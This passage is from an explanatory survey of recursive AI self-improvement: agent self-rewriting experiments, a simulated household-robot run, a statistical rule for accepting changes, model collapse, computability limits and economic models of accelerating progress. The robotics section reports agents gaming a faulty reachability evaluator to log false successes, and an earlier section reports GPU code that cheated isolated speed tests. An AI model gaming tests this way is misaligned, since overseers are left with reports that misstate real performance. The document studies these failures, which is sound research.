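The number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence of progress. According to the calculation above, 99 useless proposals would produce 4.2 accepted changes on average, and AIDE² accepted seven, two and four rewrites in its three completed runs, an average of 4.3. Four benchmarks that had no influence on the choice of rewrites provide better evidence. The final agent matched or beat the human-developed one on these, including on weather forecasting, which was unlike anything in the selection tasks.

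The final agent also cheated less, although nothing in the grade directly rewarded this. On a set of tasks about writing faster code for graphics processors, the starting agent produced code that did well in isolated speed measurements but lost its advantage in real use 55% of the time. The figure was 32% for the final agent and 39% for the human-developed one.

All of this concerns the product. Throughout the main run, the human-developed agent did the rewriting, so the improved agents never had to improve anything like themselves. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they call an ignition test:

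1. They took the best agent from the first half of the main run as the starting point.
2. In one group of runs, that agent rewrote copies of itself.
3. In the other group, the human-developed agent rewrote the same starting agent.
4. Each group had three runs of 50 steps.

The average final grade was 0.780 when the evolved agent did the rewriting and 0.782 when the human-developed one did. The evolved agent seemed to reach that level sooner, after about 20 steps instead of 40. But the runs varied too much to establish either difference, and Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive. More runs would be too expensive, because each one requires grading dozens of agents on many tasks.

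The comparison is also a hard test, because the evolved agent had to match an improver built on two years of human work, which it may have done. Comparing the evolved agents with the agent at the start of the main run would show more directly whether they had become better improvers.

### A robot that passed its tests but not its task

One long run in the census failed to make a better product, although its individual changes kept passing their tests. In *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, Wang (2026) had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol and later GPT-6 Astra try to improve the software of a simulated household robot. The target task was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge, which takes about fifteen steps. Each proposed change had to fix a recorded failure and then do well in further trials, which could include new scenes and a separate task. People could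 repair the testing equipment but not the robot's skills.

The condiments began out of sight, and in the early rounds the agents worked out that the robot needed to look around. They requested a suitable model, repaired a fault in it and built a working search skill by round 16. But after 123 rounds and several weeks, the robot had never completed the target task.

One reason was a bad evaluator, which used a sphere around the base of the robot's arm to judge whether the robot could reach an object. The agents learned to park the robot so that the object lay almost exactly on the sphere's surface. In hundreds of recorded successes, the object was within a millimetre of the surface, but the robot could not grasp it from there.

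Another reason was the length of the task. If step j succeeds with probability pⱼ once the robot reaches it, the chance of completing all m steps is

S = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ.

If a task has fifteen steps and each works 80% of the time, the robot completes the task in only 3.5% of attempts. Raising the eighth step's success rate to 90% increases this to only 4.0%. The improvement would also be hard to notice, because only about a fifth of attempts reach the eighth step. In the actual runs, more than half of the attempts at the fridge task failed at the first step, and almost none reached the fifth. The agents therefore had plenty of evidence about finding objects but very little about placing them. They did find a better way to grasp, which passed repeated tests, but the robot didn't complete any task in the next five rounds.

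The agents also had trouble telling the top shelf from the one below it. The robot's image models could find shelves but could not identify the highest, so the agents wrote geometric rules to do that. One skill grew to about three thousand lines with 33 adjustable thresholds, and still failed from new viewpoints. A model that handles images and language together identified the right shelf in all four images Wang tried. The agents could see such images themselves, but a person had to suggest giving the robot a model of that kind.

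People made 113 repairs to the evaluators, memory and other testing equipment, about two for every change the agents got accepted. Wang concludes that the agents were rarely the bottleneck. The evidence is suggestive, since the agents solved the search problem once the evaluator correctly reported that the target was out of sight. But this was a single run without a control group, and Wang switched the agents to a newer language model partway through. The run therefore cannot show how much a stronger agent or a better evaluator would have improved the results.

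### Accepting changes when the test tasks are reused

Some of the robot's apparent improvements were noise. When Wang repeated trials in which the old and new versions had given different results, nearly half of the differences disappeared. New test tasks for every decision would help, but they are expensive, so most loops reuse the same ones. Later proposals then respond to earlier scores and can become tailored to the test set.

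Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, designed a rule for this situation, called REUSE:

1. Set aside a fixed collection of test tasks that play no part in development.
2. Let the improver propose K candidates, using other data for detailed feedback.
3. Compare each candidate with the current system on the test tasks, counting only those where one succeeds and the other fails.
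4. Accept a candidate only if it wins so many of these tasks that luck is a very unlikely explanation. If several qualify, take the one with the largest gain.
5. Tell the improver which candidate won, if any, but never reveal the scores.

If the two systems differ on M tasks and the candidate wins n of them, the relevant probability is that of getting at least n heads in M tosses of a fair coin. The candidate passes if this is below a set share of

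δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p + 1)],

where t is the current round, p is the number of changes accepted so far, and α is the chance of error that the developers will tolerate over the whole run. C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose which p of the earlier rounds ended in an acceptance.

The last two terms account for reuse of the test tasks. The improver learns only which candidates won, so the test tasks can influence its proposals only through that list of decisions. The rule counts every list that could have occurred and divides the permitted error among all the candidates that could follow. The number of possible lists grows during the run, so the standard becomes stricter.

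With eight candidates per round and α = 5%, δ is about 0.16% in the first round. By the tenth round, after two accepted changes, it is about two in a billion. If half of δ goes to this test and the rest to estimating the size of the gain, a candidate whose results differ from the current system's on 100 tasks must do better on at least 67 of them in the first round and 80 in the tenth. With these thresholds, developers can be at least 95% confident that all the accepted changes are real improvements on the kind of task in the test set.

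Sun and colleagues tried the rule on a program that predicts forest types from map data. A small Qwen model proposed changes for 200 rounds, and they ran the experiment 30 times with each rule. The table shows results with 2,000 test examples. A false acceptance is an accepted change that brought no gain on 50,000 other examples.

| Rule | Real gain, in points | Accepted changes per run | False acceptances in 30 runs |
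|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the best-scoring candidate | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 |
| Search modelled on the Darwin Gödel Machine | 3.89 | 6.4 | 34 |
| Divide the permitted error equally among all comparisons | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 |

In the worst of the other methods, 20.7% of accepted changes were false. REUSE accepted no false changes and did much better than dividing the permitted error equally among rounds, partly because it allows more error in the early rounds, when large improvements are easier to find. However, accepting the best-scoring candidate produced just as good a final program. False acceptances did little harm here, so the advantage of REUSE was greater certainty about each step.

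The rule also depends on accurate scores. If the grader gives higher scores to longer answers, REUSE can accept a series of changes that only make answers longer. Even a series of real improvements would not show that the improver had got better, because showing that still requires a comparison from the same starting point.

The main practical limit is the number of test tasks. Sun and colleagues give a formula for the smallest gain their rule can reliably detect. If the old and new versions differ on a fifth of the tasks, that gain is about 4 points in the first round with 2,000 tasks. With 100 tasks, which is closer to the size of many agent benchmarks, it is about 17 points. The seven rewrites that AIDE² accepted in its main run raised its grade by less than half that in total.

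## Theoretical and economic limits on self-improvement

Experiments can show that a system has improved, but not how long it could keep improving. Researchers study that question with mathematical arguments and economic models. The mathematical arguments mainly concern either systems that get little outside information or guarantees stronger than developers need. The economic models address a more practical limit, which depends on whether better AI speeds up research enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

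### Model collapse

Yang and colleagues point out that self-improvement loops create the conditions for model collapse, because models repeatedly train on their own output. In the best-known account of the problem, published in *Nature* in 2024, Shumailov and colleagues found that models lose the rarest kinds of data (the "tails") over successive generations.

Suppose that 1% of the sentences in a collection are about beekeeping. A model learns this share exactly and writes 100 sentences, which become the only training data for the next model. The chance that none of them is about beekeeping is 37% (0.99^100), and if that happens, no later model can learn about the topic. If every generation works this way, the chance that the topic has vanished rises to about 84% after ten generations. A topic that fills 30% of the sentences is practically certain to survive the first round and should last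 much longer.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, give a formula for the average loss. Let V be the chance that two randomly chosen sentences are on different topics. If each model trains only on N sentences from the one before, the expected value after one generation is

V(next) = (1 − 1/N) × V(now).

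After 100 generations, about 63% of the variety is lost if each generation has 100 sentences, but only 0.01% is lost if each has a million. Sampling alone is therefore a small danger for a company that generates huge amounts of text, though the formula leaves out the mistakes neural networks make when they learn from a sample.

The argument assumes that each generation's output replaces all the earlier data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied that keeping the real data alongside the synthetic data prevents collapse. In the example, if each model instead adds its 100 sentences to a growing collection, the newest batch makes up half of the collection, then a third, then a quarter, so chance variations in a batch matter less each time. The total expected loss of variety stays below 0.7%, however many generations follow.

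However, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang cite Dohmatob and colleagues, who found that mixing even a tiny share of synthetic data with real data can trigger a collapse in which larger training sets stop helping. The two findings may be compatible, because a model that no longer benefits from more data need not get worse with each generation.

The argument also assumes that nobody selects among the outputs. STaR does select, by filtering outputs against known answers, and this adds outside information. However, a faulty filter can also reduce variety.

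### How much outside information is enough

Zenil and colleagues consider model collapse less important than a simpler point, which is that imitation gives a model no direction in which to improve. If a successor R trains on the output of its predecessor Q, its expected error is

H(Q) + D(Q, R),

where H(Q) is the unpredictability of the predecessor's output, which training R cannot change, and D(Q, R) measures the difference between the two models. The error is lowest when D is zero and the successor is an exact copy. Any improvement must come from something else in the loop, such as a test.

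Outside data can supply some direction. In their model, this data follows a fixed distribution P. Round t takes a share α(t) of its material from P and the rest from the current model:

Q(t+1) = α(t) P + (1 − α(t)) Q(t).

Each round multiplies the remaining gap between Q and P by 1 − α(t), where α(t) is the outside share in that round. The July 2026 survey describes an earlier version of the work, which required that the outside share not shrink towards zero. The current version corrects this by allowing the share to shrink towards zero as long as the shares add up to infinity over all rounds. With shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only 1% of the gap remains after 99 rounds, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, more than half of the gap always remains.

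Steadily increasing the number of outside examples in each round is enough to also control sampling error, even if their share falls. For instance, a loop could use 50 outside examples among 2,500 in one round and 100 among 10,000 in a later one.

This result explains how a loop can avoid drifting away from its outside data, but not how it could surpass that data, since the best the model can do is match P. The share of examples that come from outside is also a poor measure of outside influence, because a proof checker can correct a model even if the model wrote every proof. Chen, Wang and Qu reported in July that nobody had worked out the minimum rate of outside information that sustains improvement.

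According to the paper's subtitle, self-improvement and the singularity are "not near without symbolic model synthesis". Symbolic model synthesis means building explicit programs, equations or causal models and testing them against evidence. But Zenil and colleagues count any neural network that does this as meeting the condition, and many agents already write programs and test them. They name Fable and Astra as recent models that are no longer purely statistical. Their argument is therefore strongest against a closed loop of imitation, which few developers rely on alone.

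A related argument is that a computer cannot create information from nothing. According to the data-processing inequality, a theorem in information theory, the result of a calculation contains no more information about the outside world than the data it started from. Suppose a file records which of eight boxes holds a prize. The file contains all three bits of information needed to find it. A program with time to check only four entries gains two bits on average, while one that checks all eight gains three. More computation can therefore improve answers without new data, but the theorem rules out learning facts that the data doesn't contain, such as the strength of an untested alloy. To learn those, a system has to run an experiment.

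### Learning in a closed system

Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, reaches a more optimistic conclusion about systems that receive nothing from outside. He imagines an agent inside a closed system and an observer who judges its performance but cannot send the results back in. The agent can master any desired capability, he argues, if three conditions hold:

- Feedback: signals inside the system tell the agent enough about its performance and stay in line with what the observer wants.
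- Coverage: the agent's experience remains broad enough to include everything the observer cares about.
- Capacity: the agent has enough memory and computing power.

His example is a system that tries to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics. It contains a proof checker and a collection of conjectures, and the agent earns a point for each new proof of a statement in the collection. The agent can also propose lemmas, smaller results that help prove larger ones. Over time it may accumulate enough lemmas to prove the hypothesis without new information from the world.

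Schaul acknowledges that mathematics avoids most of the difficulty with feedback. For language in general, he finds no existing training method sufficient. Next-word prediction uses real text but does not closely match what people want from a model. Human preferences do match, but collecting them requires outside input, so the system is no longer closed. A reward model trained on past preferences keeps the system closed, but the agent can learn to exploit it.

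Schaul proposes having the agent play many narrow "language games", such as debates or negotiations, each with its own rules and score. This makes evaluation easier because no single score has to capture everything the observer wants, but a "meta-critic" must still judge which games are worth playing. He leaves open whether measures such as the agent's rate of learning would be good enough.

The paper states a position rather than proving a theorem. Its first condition also assumes much of what is in dispute, because a system whose feedback always matched the observer's wishes would already have solved the hardest problem in self-evaluation.

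Schaul disagrees with Zenil and colleagues less than their papers' titles suggest. He places the proof checker inside his closed system, while they treat it as an outside constraint that keeps a system open. All of them accept that a model could improve greatly using proofs it wrote itself. Most working agents meet neither definition of a closed system, since they search the web, run programs and receive new tasks from people. Experiments can also correct mistakes in the feedback, which an agent in Schaul's system cannot do directly.

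### What computability rules out

Chen, Wang and Qu describe a May 2026 paper by Lu, *The Computational Boundary of Inference*, which argues that finite self-modification keeps a system within its current "computational layer". No program can solve certain problems, such as the halting problem, which is to decide for every program and input whether the program will eventually stop. A program that rewrites itself by fixed rules is, together with those rules, still an ordinary program, so no number of rewrites will let it solve the halting problem. To move up a layer, it would need reliable access to an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can.

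This limit also applies to ordinary tools and tests, because they are programs too. The argument rules out unlimited self-improvement in one precise sense, but it implies nothing about how capable a system can become at the tasks people give it. For example, a novice-level chess program and one that beats every human belong to the same layer, as do a slow training algorithm and one a thousand times faster.

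*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the rule by which a loop accepts or rejects changes. It proves that no program that always reaches a decision can both reject every change that is not an improvement and accept every change that is. The proof uses a self-referential candidate that computes what the rule will decide about it, then performs badly if the rule will accept it and well if the rule will reject it, so the rule is wrong in either case.

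The impossibility no longer applies if developers limit the evaluation and the number of proposals. A loop can then, for example, test every candidate for ten minutes and keep the one with the best score, though that candidate may not perform best in real use. Nearly all practical loops work roughly like this, and they can tolerate some missed improvements. The Gödel machine also gives up some improvements, because it accepts only changes that it can prove useful.

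Zhang, Yuan and Zhang propose another possible limit, based on the mathematician John von Neumann's idea that machines below some level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build equally or more complex ones. They hypothesize that language models face a similar threshold, and that crossing it requires introspection, meaning a sufficiently complete description of themselves that they can simulate and modify. They find no evidence of introspection in current models, but they call it only a candidate requirement for complete, autonomous self-improvement. An agent can improve its search tool without knowing its own weights, and a research agent can train a new model without describing the old one.

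### Faster search and wider reach

*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, October 2026) distinguishes finding acceptable solutions more often from making more tasks solvable under the system's rules. Both kinds of progress can produce the same rise in a benchmark score. The second depends on what the agent may do and what its verifier accepts.

Lu tested this with small programs that combine true-or-false inputs using AND, OR and XOR (true when exactly one of its two inputs is true). The programs form a tree, with each operation passing its result to the one above. At first every operation is AND, and the agent may change only the bottom row. With four inputs, one target is

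(v₁ AND v₂) OR (v₃ AND v₄).

This should be true when the first two inputs are true and the last two are false. Under the original permissions, the top operation must remain AND, so both halves have to be true. But the second half combines two false inputs, and none of the three operations returns true for them. No search method can find a solution until the agent has permission to change the top operation.

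With eight inputs, allowing the agent to change every operation raises the number of solvable tasks from 81 to 2,187. Lu then compared two search methods that could solve exactly the same tasks. Trying programs in order took 1,094 calls to the verifier on average. When the agent received a counterexample after each failure and skipped programs that contradicted it, the average fell to about 10.

The hundredfold reduction shows that a system can make large gains without widening its reach, but it overstates the computation saved, because the agent still had to check candidates against the counterexamples itself. The experiment involved no language model, so it illustrates the distinction without showing which kind of progress real agents make. Lu states that the results do not bound how fast systems can improve in practice.

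No theorem in this literature limits what people can achieve by directing bounded loops. Chen, Wang and Qu point out that every impossibility result they survey is compatible with large gains from such work. If engineers use a loop to design a better training method, then choose a new goal and write new tests, they supply the outside information that closed systems lack. They can also change an agent's permissions when it gets stuck. It remains uncertain how fast such progress can be and whether it will speed itself up.

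### When progress accelerates

Economists approach that question with models of how research produces new technology. A standard one, which goes back to the economist Charles Jones, can take the form

dA/dt = A^(1 − b) × R^l,

where A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and R is the amount of research. For AI, A could stand for the efficiency of training algorithms. The number b measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and l measures how much extra progress comes from extra research. If l is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, because some of them duplicate each other's work.

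Now suppose that AI does the research and that R grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of technology, (dA/dt)/A, is then proportional to

A^(l − b).

If l exceeds b, growth accelerates as technology improves. If l − b is 0.5 and the first doubling takes a year, the next takes about 8.5 months and the one after that six months. The infinite series of doublings would take less than three and a half years. If l − b is −0.5, each doubling takes 41% longer than the last, and growth slows even though AI is doing all the research.

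No real system could double forever. Chen, Wang and Qu describe work by Jafari and colleagues that derives conditions under which physical limits rule out infinite growth in finite time. But even a few fast doublings could matter a great deal, so the condition is useful even if growth never becomes infinite.

The simple model also assumes that AI can do every research task. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better technology. Greater efficiency lets AI do more research on each computer, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. The tasks are complements, which means that a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. For example, if people must approve every experiment, adding more AI programmers will eventually only increase the number of experiments waiting for approval.

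### Computing power as a bottleneck

AI research also needs computers for experiments, and better algorithms alone do not provide more of them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, asked whether progress could still accelerate with a fixed stock of computers. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily research labour can replace computing power. Their conditions for explosive growth, in the notation above, are as follows.

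| Relationship between labour and computing power | Value of σ | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes: clever planning can replace experiments | above 1 | l > b |
| Intermediate case | 1 | (1 − γ)l > b, where γ is the weight of computing power in research |
| Complements: each idea needs its experiments | below 1 | b < 0, so ideas get easier to find |

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the intermediate case for technology in general. It suggests weighting cognitive labour at 0.7, based on labour's share of research spending, so l would have to be more than about 1.4 times b. The condition in the last case is much harder to meet. If ideas got easier to find as technology advanced, growth could explode with human researchers alone, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

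To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, a period when computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond to such a change by buying much more computing power per employee, the two inputs look like substitutes. The resulting estimate of σ was 2.58, high enough to allow an explosion if l exceeds b.

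Their second version counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. If computing power becomes ten times cheaper but the largest models need a hundred times as much of it, each full-size experiment costs ten times more. This version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that labour cannot replace large experiments at all.

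The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to estimate many of the wages and the mix of chips. They also assumed that research always used a third as much computing power as training. This holds the number of full-size experiments constant, although it is one of the inputs whose effect they wanted to measure. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

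Neither version fully covers the ways around a bottleneck. Researchers often test ideas on small models and predict how they will work on large ones. Whitfill and Wu treat the benefit of this practice as fixed, but AI systems might become better at such predictions and so need fewer large experiments. Companies can also use their revenue to buy more computers. This is slower than improving software, but a model that assumes a fixed stock of computers leaves it out.

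### Current estimates

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, September 2026) presents a broader model of when AI progress would accelerate without any increase in outside inputs such as human labour and computing power for training. In this model, fully automating AI research would not guarantee acceleration, because the next ideas might be too hard to find. Progress could also accelerate without full automation, since the feedback could be strong enough while people still do some of the work.

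The central loop runs from better algorithms to more capable models, and from those back to better algorithms. Its strength is a product of three elasticities, each of which gives the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%:

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on capability).

Progress accelerates only if the product is above 1. If the three values are 0.8, 0.5 and 2, for example, the product is 0.8, and progress from this loop alone would gradually slow. Doubling any one of the values would raise the product to 1.6.

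Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They calculate that progress becomes self-sustaining if each additional point on the index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents launched. Over ten points, productivity would grow to about 2.4 times its original level at 9% per point, and to about 4 times at 15%. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", but find ample evidence that they have been strengthening.

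The gap between 9% and 15% is small compared with the uncertainty. The 9% figure relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, but helping engineers write code is not the same as producing better algorithms. The threshold depends partly on how fast algorithms have been improving, and estimates of that rate for the whole process of building a model range from 3.5 to 10 times a year. All else equal, using the higher figure instead of the lower would nearly double the estimated return to research and nearly halve the threshold.

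Even if progress accelerates, the acceleration may not last. Suppose that training a model has two parts, each of which uses half of the computing power. If AI makes one part ten times as efficient, the total computing power needed falls by 45%. Making that part a million times as efficient would reduce the total by just under 50%, because the other part has not changed. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations "growth spurts" and expect the largest boosts where results are easy to check. For example, AlphaEvolve greatly sped up one component of model training at Google, but this shortened total training time by only 1%.

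An acceleration could also be narrow. AI systems might become extremely good at improving algorithms but improve more slowly at medicine or management, perhaps because those fields provide less useful data. Measures of progress inside AI companies would then rise much faster than the economy grows.

Better data would narrow the range of plausible answers. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide their research spending, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They found no public data on one important input, the computing power that companies use to run AI systems that do research.
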